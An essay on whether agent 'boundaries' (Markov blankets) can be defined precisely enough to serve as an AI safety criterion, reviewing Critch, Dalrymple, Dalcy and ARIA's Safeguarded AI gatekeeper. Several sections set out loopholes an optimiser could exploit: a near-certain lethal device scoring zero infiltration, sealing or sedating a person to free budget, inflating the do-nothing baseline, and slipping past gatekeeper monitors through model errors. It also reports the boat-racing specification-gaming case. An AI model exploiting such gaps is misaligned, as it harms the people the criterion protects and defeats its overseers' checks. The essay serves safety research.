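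A safety rule based on boundaries could work even if boundaries exist only in our models. Contour lines exist only on maps, yet a council can forbid building above the 300-metre contour, and builders can obey, because the height of the ground is real and everybody measures it from the same sea level. An AI safety rule would similarly need something in the world that Markov blankets reliably track, and an agreed way of measuring it.

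A separate worry is that exact blankets hardly ever occur. Aguilera and Buckley (2022) point out in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* that living things and their surroundings constantly act on each other, and that this tight coupling makes blankets highly unusual. This is a problem for theories that need perfect independence. Critch requires only that leakage be small, so for him the question is mostly how small it is in practice.

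### A grasshopper that may hop either way

In November 2023, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that seemed to rule out Markov blankets as the boundaries of agents.

Suppose a physical model divides a lawn into small squares, with one node for the contents of each square at each moment. A grasshopper sits in square 5. If a shadow falls on it, it will hop to square 4, and otherwise to square 6. Someone tries to pick a set of nodes that contains the grasshopper and nothing else. If the set includes both square 4 and square 6 after the hop, it will contain some empty air. If it includes only square 4, it misses the grasshopper whenever no shadow falls. If it includes neither, it misses the grasshopper after the hop in both cases.

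The problem would not arise for a grasshopper that never moved or always hopped to square 4. But almost all agents move in response to what they encounter, so the problem is general.

Waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help, because a blanket is a fact about the probabilities in a model before anyone fills in the values. Once an observer knows every value, there is nothing more to learn about any node from the others, so every set of nodes is trivially a blanket. A modeller who instead starts with a single node for "the grasshopper", wherever it happens to be, has already identified the grasshopper and doesn't need a blanket to find it.

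John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Eisenstat's notion of a blanket was too narrow. The blanket can be any variable that makes the inside and outside independent, including one calculated from the nodes in the physical model, rather than only a set of those nodes. "The temperature at the surface of the grasshopper's skin" is such a variable. It refers to square 4 if the grasshopper is there and to square 6 otherwise. Wentworth still thought the simplest version of the theory was missing something about where the agent is.

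Demski accepted the main point. He marked his post as no longer endorsed and added that his argument had unnecessarily assumed that blankets must relate neatly to a causal model. Critch needs to distinguish influence going in from influence going out, and a causal model supplies that direction. Demski still found it hard to see how to recover the direction if the blanket's variables are unrelated to any causal model.

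In a causal model, an arrow from one variable to another means, roughly, that changing the first would change the second. It is clear what changing the light on a fixed square of lawn involves. But someone can change the light at the grasshopper's eye either by switching on a lamp or by carrying the grasshopper into the sun. The variable changes by the same amount either way, though only the lamp leaves the grasshopper where it chose to be. A safety criterion should treat these acts differently, but the variable's value doesn't show which one took place.

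Critch's own definition partly avoids this objection. His viscera, boundary and environment are features of the entire state of the world and don't have to be regions of space, so they can follow a grasshopper as it moves. His time steps also provide some direction, because the present affects the future and not the reverse. But Garrabrant had told him in 2022 that thinking in terms of physical nodes at all was a mistake. Garrabrant wanted to treat boundaries as features of the world, but admitted that his own mathematics for such features could not yet handle the direction in which information flows. Demski found much the same gap a year later.

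Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, have since described an algorithm that labels every small element of a system as inside, boundary or outside, and lets the labels change over time so that the boundary can move. An element must be part of the boundary before it can go from inside to outside. Friston once wrote that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because the gas in it is replaced almost instantly. The algorithm can follow a flame along a fuse, since the label moves even though the fuse doesn't. It also correctly labelled the parts of a simulated cell. A hopping grasshopper should be no harder in principle, so Eisenstat's argument now looks like a reason to use moving boundaries rather than a reason to give up on boundaries.

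### Too many boundaries

A system has many possible boundaries, and choosing among them is harder when they move. Beck and Ramstead say that a Markov blanket shows only that a system can be divided in two at that place, "and nothing else". Every tiny element has a blanket at every instant. The number of possible blankets grows very rapidly with the number of parts, and searching for them is a hard computational problem even when they stay still. An AI therefore needs a further principle to identify which blankets belong to things. Beck and Ramstead use Occam's razor, preferring the division that gives the simplest account of how the whole system behaves.

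Simplicity is a sensible guide for physics, but it is hard to see why it should pick out the beings that matter. For example, the simplest account of a football stadium might treat the crowd as a fluid, with no boundaries around individual people.

The philosopher Andy Clark thinks the mathematics cannot determine which boundary to use. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, he describes living things as layers of blankets, from the parts of a cell up to the whole animal and beyond. A spider's web, for example, may count as part of the system that keeps the spider alive. Blankets also change during a life. No single blanket lasts as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and people change theirs when they get spectacles, a pacemaker or a cane. Clark concludes that no blanket is privileged in itself, and that the one we attend to depends on what we are trying to explain.

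This matters because the choice of blanket can decide whether an act is a violation. Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto who keeps information in a notebook that other people would keep in their heads, and they argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Suppose an AI tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, alters an address in the notebook overnight. The result of the toss can't be predicted from Otto or his notebook. The infiltration is 1 bit if his boundary includes the notebook, because the AI has written a random bit directly into his viscera. It is zero if his boundary runs along his skin, because the notebook is then part of the environment and the new address reaches him through his eyes the next morning.

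An AI can't avoid this question by protecting every boundary it finds. Bacteria and cancer cells have membranes too, so antibiotics and chemotherapy would count as violating a huge number of boundaries. Someone has to decide which of these systems are moral patients.

Dalrymple expects people to decide where boundaries lie. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he writes that his main plan is for humans to help create the AI's list of what exists in the world, and that picking out the things with boundaries could be a layer of interpretation on top. As a possible bonus, he also considered building the concept of a boundary into the way the AI forms models, so that it would be more likely to recognise moral patients by itself. If people tell the AI who the people are, most of the surplus Markov blankets stop mattering, but the boundary no longer comes from the mathematics alone.

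### Agents that a computer finds for itself

Telling an AI whom to protect doesn't help it notice beings that nobody thought to list, and some researchers are trying to detect agents from unlabelled data. Gunnar Zarncke's code for *Unsupervised agent discovery*, released in December 2025, uses five steps to process a table of unlabelled measurements over time.

1. It discards variables that hardly change.
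2. It groups the rest into a number of clusters, according to how much information they share.
3. It tests whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, allowing a small leakage, ε.
4. If the tests fail, it tries again with fewer clusters.
5. It sorts each cluster's variables into senses, actions and internal states.

Zarncke tried this on simulated agents with very simple rules. When agents shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program soon merged them into one. This happens because two agents that influence each other a lot leak more than ε, so they fail the test in the fourth step and end up in the same cluster when the number of clusters is reduced. A married couple who leak 0.2 bits per step into each other would count as one agent if ε is 0.1 and as two if it is 0.3.

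The program also merged agents that did exactly the same thing, even if they were far apart. It treated a row of solar panels as a single agent because they all responded to the sun in the same way. An AI that relied on this method might treat a platoon marching in step as one large creature, and a soldier's death as a minor injury to that creature.

These are early results from toy simulations, and real people are never so alike. But some of the other limits acknowledged in the post are harder to overcome. The method needs to observe an agent's internal states, which isn't possible with humans, and Critch would count it as exfiltration if it were possible. An unmeasured common cause can put the edges in the wrong place. The number of calculations rises steeply with the number of variables. The method can't yet find agents in real-world data, though its defenders can fairly point out that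 people find one another in messy data all the time, so the task must be possible.

Another approach is to test how things respond to changes. DeepMind (2022) proposed that agents are systems that change their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. If someone moves the cheese to the other end of a maze, for example, a mouse will learn a new route but a rolling marble won't. Lakin asked a member of the group behind this work whether the method could find agents in the real world, and remembers the answer as a vague "possibly". Even a perfect version would find the wrong set of beings for a safety rule, because it would include a chess program that adapts to a change in the rules and exclude a patient under general anaesthetic.

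*Artificial Empathy* (2026) suggests that an AI could identify agents by comparing them with itself. The AI first learns some unrelated task, then looks for parts of its surroundings whose behaviour it can predict from variations on its own, and counts those as agents. This might work well for creatures that resemble the AI, but it risks overlooking those that don't, which could include humans.

The designer's aims can also decide where a boundary lies. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, adapts Beck and Ramstead's algorithm for product design. His version searches for a surface that fits the data and also does what the designer wants, such as keeping a drink warm. Clear data largely determine where the surface is, but when the data are completely uninformative, the designer's requirements alone determine it. A gradual change in the requirements can then make the answer jump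 from one kind of surface to another. This is an advantage in product design, but if engineers located people's boundaries in a similar way, the engineers' requirements would have the most influence in disputed cases.

### Agency and the frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), a group mostly from Google DeepMind, argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no detector could be neutral. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a choice the observer makes beforehand, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

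In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick may use it both to feel and to act, so one could draw the boundary around the person alone or around the person and the stick. The source of action also depends on how the system is described, since earlier work shows that the same system can contain an agent under one choice of causal variables and none under another. Goals are even easier to find. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive on one reading and rigid on another.

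The stick example mostly shows that there are many boundaries. Two observers could agree that both the person and the person with the stick exist. The points about variables, goals and adaptation go further, because they concern a single system whose boundary everyone accepts. They affect Critch's account too, since his living systems have to make decisions that keep themselves going. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical so far. They haven't given a formal proof or precisely defined a frame, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

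One objection, made in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), is that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. The paper proposes instead to sort systems into three classes by how they process information, so that only systems in the highest class can count as agents.

But a quantity can depend on a frame and still be factual. A hill's height depends on where it is measured from, but once surveyors have settled on sea level, the height doesn't depend on what anyone wants it to be. If agency works the same way, a safety rule has to specify the frame in writing in advance. Choosing the frame for its usefulness would be a mistake, because the frame that is useful for an AI may not include people.

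*Agency in Physics* (2020) argues that when we call something an agent, we leave out some of the physical causes of its behaviour. For example, the piston that compresses a gas might be pushed by a person who freely decided to push it or by air blowing downhill. We call the person an agent when our account ignores what made them push. An AI that could trace all those causes would not need to ignore any. A similar point came up when Dalrymple said he would want an AI to treat humans as players in a game, even if its model was good enough that it more naturally saw them as NPCs, the characters the computer controls. Lakin replied that if you had a detailed brain scan of someone and could simulate it, they would no longer be sovereign from your perspective. So the more capable an AI is, the less its designers can leave it to decide for itself whether to treat humans as agents.

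### Birth, death and a company with no premises

Miyazono, commenting on Dalrymple's dialogue with Lakin, asked when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary. If a fetus has none, it is part of the woman's viscera, and a drug that harms only the fetus counts as a harm to her. If it has one, she is part of its environment. Oxygen, food and alcohol reach it through the placenta rather than its senses, so she crosses its boundary constantly. An AI that defended boundaries would then have a reason to stop her from drinking alcohol, but it could do so only by interfering with her.

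Biology offers more than one way to define an organism's boundary. A commenter on LessWrong recalled a discussion in which Michael Levin seemed to define it by a shared electromagnetic field, while Bernardo Kastrup seemed to define it by a shared metabolism. A woman and her fetus might count as one organism or two under either definition, depending on how much sharing is required.

One could say that a child separates gradually. The person who raised the case with Critch asked whether boundaries become complete at 10, 15 or 20. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) gives every point in space a number from 0 to 1 for how independent the inside and outside are, given a blanket there. This describes gradual separation better than a yes or no does. But a midwife still needs to know what she may do today. Statistical independence is also a poor measure of how much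 protection someone deserves, since a sealed thermos flask would score higher than a newborn baby.

At the end of life, a person may stop meeting different parts of Critch's definition at different times. A man whose brain has permanently stopped working may still have warm skin and a beating heart if a ventilator breathes for him. Switching off the ventilator helps to destroy his boundary if it rests on metabolism, but if it rests on decision-making, the boundary has already gone. Miyazono's question about euthanasia depends on the same choice. Using decision-making as the test also creates a danger. A woman with advanced dementia who eats only when somebody feeds her has largely stopped sustaining herself, and a strict reading of the definition might exclude her just when she most needs protection.

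A company with no premises has the opposite problem, since it makes plenty of decisions but has no physical boundary. Suppose its 40 employees work from home, its files are on rented servers and its products are software. Only passwords, contracts and an entry in a company register separate its inside from its outside. An AI that copies its files has read its viscera, even though the files were in somebody else's building. The AI could also empty the company without breaking into anything, by hiring all its staff on the same day. To tell where the company ends, the AI has to read the contracts, and courts decide what those mean. Zarncke's post raises a version of this problem for safety, because an agent built on a language model may also be spread over many computers and rely on human operators, which makes it powerful but hard to detect.

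### Would agreement be enough?

Critch describes the meaning of boundaries as relatively objective or "intersubjectively verifiable", which means that different observers can check it and get the same answer. He doesn't need boundaries to be independent of every observer. Lakin has conceded that whether a boundary has been pierced need not be objective either. For both of them, agreement could replace objectivity.

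Agreement about where a boundary lies is enough for some purposes. Two armies that recognise the same river as the border can avoid a war, even if nothing in physics makes the river a border. Agreement also makes a rule enforceable, because an inspector and an AI company can't argue over whether the AI broke it. But observers can agree that a bacterium's membrane is a boundary and still disagree about whether anyone should protect it. They can also agree on the wrong boundary. In slave-owning societies, the people whose opinions counted broadly agreed that a slave's body was another person's property, so an AI that had learned its boundaries from them would have returned runaway slaves to their owners.

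A second difficulty is deciding whose agreement counts. If several AI systems all treat a platoon as one creature, their agreement does not protect the individual soldiers.

Commenters on Critch's post disagree more sharply about whether boundaries exist to be discovered at all. One described two people locked in a tiny closet, who can't keep any personal space and have to cooperate without it. On this view, people should ask which boundaries would work in their situation, given their goals. Another commenter replied that nobody sets boundaries. The closet example seems to include both boundaries that people set and boundaries that they don't. Nobody decided that the two people have separate nervous systems, but how close one may stand to the other is a convention that changes when they are locked in.

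Miyazono's position fits this mixture, since he leaves only some boundaries to preference, law or custom. He guesses that the other boundaries might be enough to preserve life, but his own questions about the fetus and euthanasia count against this. Both concern life and death, and he lists them as cases where preferences matter.

Still, most of the disputed cases are edge cases. A bullet that hits an adult bystander crosses a boundary whether one draws it around her cells, her skin or her belongings. The same is true of an engineered virus that kills millions. Every serious way of drawing the boundary includes these victims, and for a criterion that aims at bare minimum safety, that matters much more than disagreement over whether Otto's notebook is part of him.

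Designers could also make the AI cautious where frames disagree, by having it respect a boundary if any of several approved frames contains it. This would hardly restrict a robot around the cane or the notebook, since it rarely has a good reason to touch either. The rule works less well in pregnancy, where respecting one possible boundary can mean crossing another. Somebody has to settle such cases in advance, as courts and parliaments already do when they define death, regulate abortion and register companies, though their answers differ between countries.

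Following the law has the practical advantage that Miyazono pointed out, but it also lets governments remove people from the AI's protection. A parliament that can decide where a company's boundary lies could also decide that some minority has no boundary worth respecting. To rely on the law safely, the designers would have to write into the AI that every human being who has been born and has not died counts, whatever any government says, and let the law settle property, companies and the exact moments of birth and death.

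## Can the criterion be stated precisely enough to bind an optimiser?

A considerate tenant can follow a vague rule. If his landlady asks him not to play the guitar at night, he doesn't play the drums instead, because he knows why she asked. An optimiser searches many possible plans for the one that scores best on a stated objective within stated limits. Even if it has an accurate model of what the landlady wants, her wishes aren't part of the score, so it will choose the drums if they score best and the rule mentions only guitars.

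The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a related problem in 1975, when he wrote in a paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. AI researchers call the same problem in AI systems specification gaming. In a 2016 example from OpenAI, researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat never finished the race, but circled a lagoon and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored about 20% more than human players.

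That boat did no harm outside its game, but a boundary criterion has to hold up when an optimiser searches through plans for real hospitals and power grids. Anyone proposing a definition therefore needs to ask which of the plans it permits would score highest. Critch knew about this difficulty, and in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he lists "mild optimization", the problem of designing AI systems that don't optimise more than they have to, among the problems that a better account of boundaries might help to solve. But the boundary criterion may not work until mild optimisation has been solved.

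### A killing that scores zero

Suppose an AI has hidden a device near a woman who doesn't know it exists. At the next time step, the device either kills her, with probability p, or does nothing, depending on a random setting inside it. Everything else in the outside world affects her only through her senses.

An observer who can see the device's setting knows whether she is about to die, while an observer who can't see it knows only p. The difference between them is the uncertainty in a coin that lands heads with probability p, so Critch's infiltration, in bits, is

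H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance that the device kills her | Infiltration (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

By this measure, a 99% chance of killing her is no worse than a 1% chance, and certain death doesn't count as a crossing. An AI trying to lower its score would make the weapon more reliable. For the same reason, the measure misses a device that always writes a 1 into someone's memory, but missing a murder is much harder to accept.

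Real killings would score above zero, because Critch's variables describe everything, including details that vary, such as a bullet's exact path. But a shooting's score would then reflect how much the wounds vary from one shot to the next, so a marksman would still score lower than a poor shot.

The result also depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. Suppose two inspectors look at the case before the device goes off. One has heard a rumour that the AI has set it to kill, and thinks the rumour is as likely true as false. The other knows the AI has done so from reading its plan. The killing scores 1 bit with the first inspector's probabilities and zero with the second's. A program that checks an AI's plans is in the second inspector's position, because it has to assume the AI will carry them out.

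### Gliders in an empty world

Critch starts with a probability distribution over the world's possible initial states and a rule for how likely each state is to lead to each possible next one. Together these determine the probability of every possible history, and he calculates infiltration from those probabilities. If the world starts in one exact state and the rule is deterministic, only one history is possible, so the calculated infiltration is zero regardless of what anyone does to anyone else.

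The forum writer Dalcy ran into this problem when thinking about Lenia, an artificial world in which simple rules produce patterns that hold together as they glide around. A robust glider seems to have a boundary because it stays in one piece when bullets or other patterns come at it. But Critch's formula can capture this only if some of the possible histories contain bullets.

Dalcy suspects that if every possible history has a single glider crossing an otherwise empty world, many ways of dividing up that world would show very little infiltration or exfiltration. Some of those divisions would have nothing to do with the glider. Adding guns, bullets and rival patterns would rule out these accidental boundaries, but someone has to decide what to add and how often it appears. Dalcy would give little weight to a history whose starting conditions were arranged so precisely that everything decayed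 into noise, but admits this judgment feels subjective.

Dalcy allows that the physical world may have one true distribution, which all observers could work out. That would remove the choice, but it wouldn't protect the woman from the device. If the AI is reliable, the true probability that it kills her is close to 1, so the infiltration is close to zero.

An optimiser could also make a person's surroundings more like the empty world. At each step, infiltration can't exceed the uncertainty that remains about the environment once an observer knows everything about her:

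I( (V′, A′) ; E | V, A, P ) ≤ H( E | V, A, P )

If eight combinations of draughts, germs and vibrations are equally likely to surround a person at a given moment, the infiltration can be as high as 3 bits. In a sealed room with filtered air and a constant temperature, only one combination is possible, so the infiltration must be zero. Infiltration also can't exceed the uncertainty about her own next state and actions, so an AI could lower it by sedating her.

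An AI that minimises infiltration has an obvious reason to seal her in the room, but an AI that only has to stay under a ceiling may have a reason too. Suppose the ceiling is an average of 0.01 bits per step over 1,000 steps, which allows 10 bits in all. If ordinary life already uses 8 bits, the AI has 2 left for its own crossings. Sealing her in the room would block those 8 bits, so the AI could use all 10 itself.

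Dalcy concludes that the distribution should come from stable mechanisms in the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a scarce supply of food. Researchers would model those mechanisms first, then test a boundary by intervening on them, much as DeepMind's method finds agents by changing the effects of their actions. In the woman's case, they would find that she dies if someone sets the device to fire and lives if someone sets it not to. The device therefore affects her without going through her senses, however certain it is to go off.

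Testing by intervention catches the killing, but it also catches much that is harmless. If someone removed all the oxygen from her house, she would die, so by the same test the air is constantly affecting her insides. Oxygen that is always there and a device that always kills are both constants, which interventions detect but mutual information misses. Dalcy could exclude the oxygen on the ground that no ordinary mechanism removes it, but an AI might build one. When another writer asked whether mutual information and causation might be linked, Dalcy guessed that the theory would need a separate measure for each.

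### What would have happened otherwise

Dalrymple's definition compares what happens if the AI acts with what happens if it does not, so it distinguishes the device, which is there only because the AI acted, from the oxygen, which would have been there anyway.

His test compares the errors of a bounded model of a person with those of a freer model. Suppose the designers fitted the bounded model in advance to how people usually live, and it gives the woman a one in a million chance of dying at the next step. Her death then has a surprisal of −log₂ 10⁻⁶, or about 20 bits. The freer model has information about the device, so its surprisal is zero. If p is the chance that the device kills her, the expected loss is about 20p bits, which is 10 bits at even odds and 20 bits if her death is certain. Making the device more reliable now makes the score worse, as it should.

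Critch could make a similar repair. He measures how well a decision rule describes a person but leaves open which rules to consider. If he allows every conceivable rule, one of them predicts that a woman in exactly this state dies at exactly this moment, and it fits perfectly. If he allows only simpler rules, which have to describe how she responds over her whole life, they all predict that she will go on living, so her death is a large error. As with Dalrymple's bounded model, the protection comes from what the designers assume about a normal life.

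Dalrymple's definition also needs to specify what counts as the AI not acting, and each obvious answer leaves a loophole that an optimiser could exploit. Suppose an AI pulls a man out of a fire in January and kills him in June. A comparison with a world in which the AI never existed would not count the killing as harm, because the man still lived five months longer. Comparing each decision with doing nothing at that moment catches the killing, but it allows an AI driving a lorry to run down a pedestrian on purpose, provided the lorry would have hit him anyway if the AI had let go of the controls.

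A better baseline for the lorry might be to brake and pull over. The first thesis for Dalrymple's ARIA programme, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposes giving a system a backup controller that takes over when the checker can't verify the main one. Designers could compare each action with handing control to the backup. They would have to design a sensible backup for every job, but engineers already do something like this for lifts and nuclear reactors.

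The thesis also gives an example of a specification that limits the chance of the AI harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This differs from limiting total harm. Suppose a woman at home depends on an electric ventilator, and one of 100 equally likely storms will hit. Without the AI, she would lose power in 10 of them. With the AI running the grid, she would lose power in only three, but in those three she would have kept power without the AI. The AI lowers her risk from 10% to 3%, yet it fails any limit below 3%, because the specification compares the outcomes with and without the AI for each storm. Such a rule stops an AI from trading one person's life for another's, but it could also prevent a useful system from running the grid.

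Nobody can observe what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, so this has to be estimated with a model. If, under the model, the woman with the device near her had a 90% chance of dying that day anyway, killing her with certainty counts as only a 10% chance of harm. An AI that can influence the model therefore has a reason to make the world in which it does nothing look as dangerous as possible.

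### Is every definition bound to fail?

Each repair so far has required another choice, and some people suspect that every further repair will too. One of them is the commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* who thought that consent made membranes redundant. The commenter argues that a tight membrane leaves easy ways to hurt the person inside, and that if somebody claimed an entire American state as their membrane, everyone else living there would constantly pierce it. They conclude that no reasonably precise definition can be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety.

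The definitions tried so far fit this pattern. The infiltration definition permits certain death, Dalrymple's test permits starvation, and a ban on every crossing forbids breathing near other people. But these three failures don't show that a fourth definition would fail, and a reply in the thread points out that the argument makes a claim about all membranes without justifying it step by step. The argument also holds the criterion to a higher standard than Lakin and Dalrymple do, since both expect to need other rules as well. Laws against assault are useful even though they have vague edges and don't guarantee anyone's safety, though they work mostly against people who aren't constantly searching for loopholes.

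Another commenter conjectured that someone will be able to prove a more formal version. In this version, an AI must preserve a property of the membrane chosen at random, without reference to what is inside. This requirement would very probably be either too weak to stop an adversary from damaging the inside or so strict that it does damage itself. Damage here means moving the person towards a state that they rank lower by their own preferences.

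Two women may look exactly alike even though one has a severe peanut allergy. A rule that considers only the outside of their bodies must treat them the same way. If it lets an AI serve them peanuts, the woman with the allergy may die, and if it doesn't, the other misses a snack she would have enjoyed.

However, designers don't pick properties at random. Programmers write programs that work, even though almost every random string of characters fails as a program. The commenter calls the conjecture a counting argument and takes it to show only that designers must do better than choosing simple properties at random. The conjecture also doesn't quite apply to the existing proposals. Critch's formula includes the viscera, and Dalrymple's model of a person also has an inside, although neither records whether a change there is welcome. The allergic woman can also tell the AI about her allergy,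 which brings the problem back to consent.

Thomas Cederborg, who came up with the case of Steve and his enemy Bob, worries that a clever AI could hurt Steve in ways its designers did not foresee. He compares a membrane to a box meant to contain an AI, where closing every gap humans can find isn't enough. He has in mind an AI built to do what humanity as a whole wants, because he thinks a tiny group of fanatics who believe heretics deserve eternal torture could end up dominating its goals. He doesn't claim that membranes are useless against other dangers.

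It is worth working out how much depends on the AI wanting to do harm. Suppose that one in every million plans permitted by a definition is catastrophic, and that an AI looks through ten million permitted plans, chosen at random. The chance that it comes across at least one catastrophic plan is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷) ≈ 0.99995

An AI whose goal is to cause a catastrophe will then choose that plan, while one whose goal is to run a railway will choose whichever plan runs the trains best. If catastrophic plans are no better or worse for the trains than other plans, the chance that it picks one is still one in a million, however many it searches. But if they are the best plans for the trains, perhaps because they divert electricity from hospitals, it will pick one 99.995% of the time, even though harming people is not its goal. If it searched only 1,000 plans, it would pick one about 0.1% of the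 time.

So Cederborg's point applies to any powerful optimiser whose goal competes with people's safety, not just to malicious systems, and the danger grows with the size of the search.

This suggests limiting the search. Someone else in the thread wanted to give AI systems only narrow tasks and wipe their memory after each one, so that a bricklaying robot would start afresh after every wall. They argued that engineers make machines safe by combining many simple measures, not with difficult mathematics. They would rather keep a nuclear weapon from going off by accident by pulling out a plug that breaks hundreds of circuits than by trusting a software check. Someone replied that rockets are a counterexample, and that checking whether a simple measure works may itself take complicated mathematics. Narrow tasks seem safer, but somebody will still want an AI to plan for an entire power grid.

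### Checking plans against a model

Dalrymple's first thesis describes a "gatekeeper", a set of AI components that keeps another AI within agreed limits. He never proposed to give an optimiser the boundary criterion and let it act freely in the world. Under his scheme, AI systems and human experts would build a mathematical model of the part of the world relevant to a particular job, and write the safety specification in the same language. An AI would then look for a proof that the system meets the specification for a limited period, and a small, trusted program would check the proof.

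This at least partly answers several of the objections. People audit the model, so an AI can't quietly exaggerate how dangerous the world would be without the AI. The model can list the people to protect, so the AI doesn't have to find their boundaries in raw data. Cederborg's comparison with closing gaps one at a time is also somewhat less persuasive, because a proof covers every case in the model, including attacks nobody has thought of.

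The plan also makes Dalcy's problem easier. Dalrymple wants the modelling language to handle unknowns that have no agreed probability. If experts can say only that the yearly chance of a flood is between 1% and 5%, the proof has to hold for every figure in that range, so nobody has to choose one. This doesn't help with the lethal device, because the AI's plan includes it whatever the chance of a flood. The specification has to rule out the device, and the comparison with doing nothing would do that.

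An optimiser can still exploit mistakes in the model. If the experts assume that a hospital's emergency generator always starts, a plan that cuts the mains supply will look harmless. Dalrymple therefore also wants monitors that check incoming measurements against the model while the system is running and flag any that don't fit. But a monitor might not detect that the generator is broken until the hospital has already lost power.

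The thesis doesn't use the boundary criterion. Its sample specification limits the chance of injury, and the people building the model would have to define "injured". Dalrymple published the first version in February 2024, the same month as his dialogue with Lakin, in which he said what he still wanted from boundaries, so he probably hadn't changed his mind about them when he left them out of the thesis. He was planning general tools, and whoever used them for an electricity grid or a clinical trial would supply the specification.

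### How the programme changed

Dalrymple founded Safeguarded AI, a programme with a budget of £59 million. He originally hoped it would create a scientific consensus that using powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees would still produce enough economic value to make the restriction worthwhile.

In November 2025, ARIA published an interview in which Dalrymple explained why he was changing course. The programme had been about to choose a team to train specialised AI for the gatekeeper, but he now thought it more likely than not that he would choose nobody, because ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA cancelled the competition and moved the £18 million set aside for it into the mathematical tools.

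The programme also dropped its plan to demonstrate the gatekeeper in physical systems such as power grids, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA is now giving eight projects a total of £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and the page lists Dalrymple as a technical adviser.

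The second thesis appeared in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. This thesis doesn't mention the boundaries of persons either, but it still includes the comparison with doing nothing, as an example of a specification that limits the chance of a harmful outcome.

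Neither thesis reports that anyone tried the boundary criterion and found it failed. But the best-funded attempt to build the machinery Dalrymple wanted for the criterion has gone ahead without it, and nobody is now building a gatekeeper that all powerful AI would have to pass through.

### Proving the wrong thing

AI has made it much easier to prove that a plan or a program meets a specification. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one takes little work, so people can leave the search to an AI they don't trust and rely on a small checker. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that such a checker would be much harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover all cases, not just the tested ones. Ammann cites an older American project as evidence that the approach works. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real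 systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

A proof shows only that a plan meets the specification in a particular model. If the specification capped infiltration, a checker could correctly certify a plan to kill everyone in a city at noon, as long as the plan was certain to work in the model. Faster proofs would make this more dangerous, because an optimiser could get many more plans past the same faulty specification.

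Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to understand and audit carefully. Her programme is developing ways for AI to help by pointing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If asked for ways to hurt people that a definition of boundaries allows, an AI should quickly come up with the lethal device and the sealed room. Designers could then fix the definition before anyone relied on it, but Cederborg's worry about a system cleverer than the one that helped them would remain.

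The programme also expects to ask people what they want. Specifications reflect choices about acceptable risks and competing preferences, so Ammann wants procedures for the people affected to deliberate about those choices. Dalrymple's original plan also involved preferences. In a summary quoted in *Gaia Network*, a forum post that proposes a gradual route to the same goal, the AI adheres to "coarse preferences" as well as avoiding catastrophes. Boundaries were supposed to reduce the need for preferences. For an electricity grid, asking people seems better, because they mainly disagree about who should lose power first, and boundaries don't settle that.

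Boundaries around computers are a more promising subject for proofs. Lakin has suggested using cryptography and formal methods so that only the programs that need a particular part of a computer's memory can read or change it. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's favourite idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Critch's original examples of boundaries also included a firewall. A firewall's designers can write down which messages may pass because they built the channels, whereas nobody has a complete list of the channels for a human body. An intruder might still learn something from the machine's electricity use if the designers left that out of their model.
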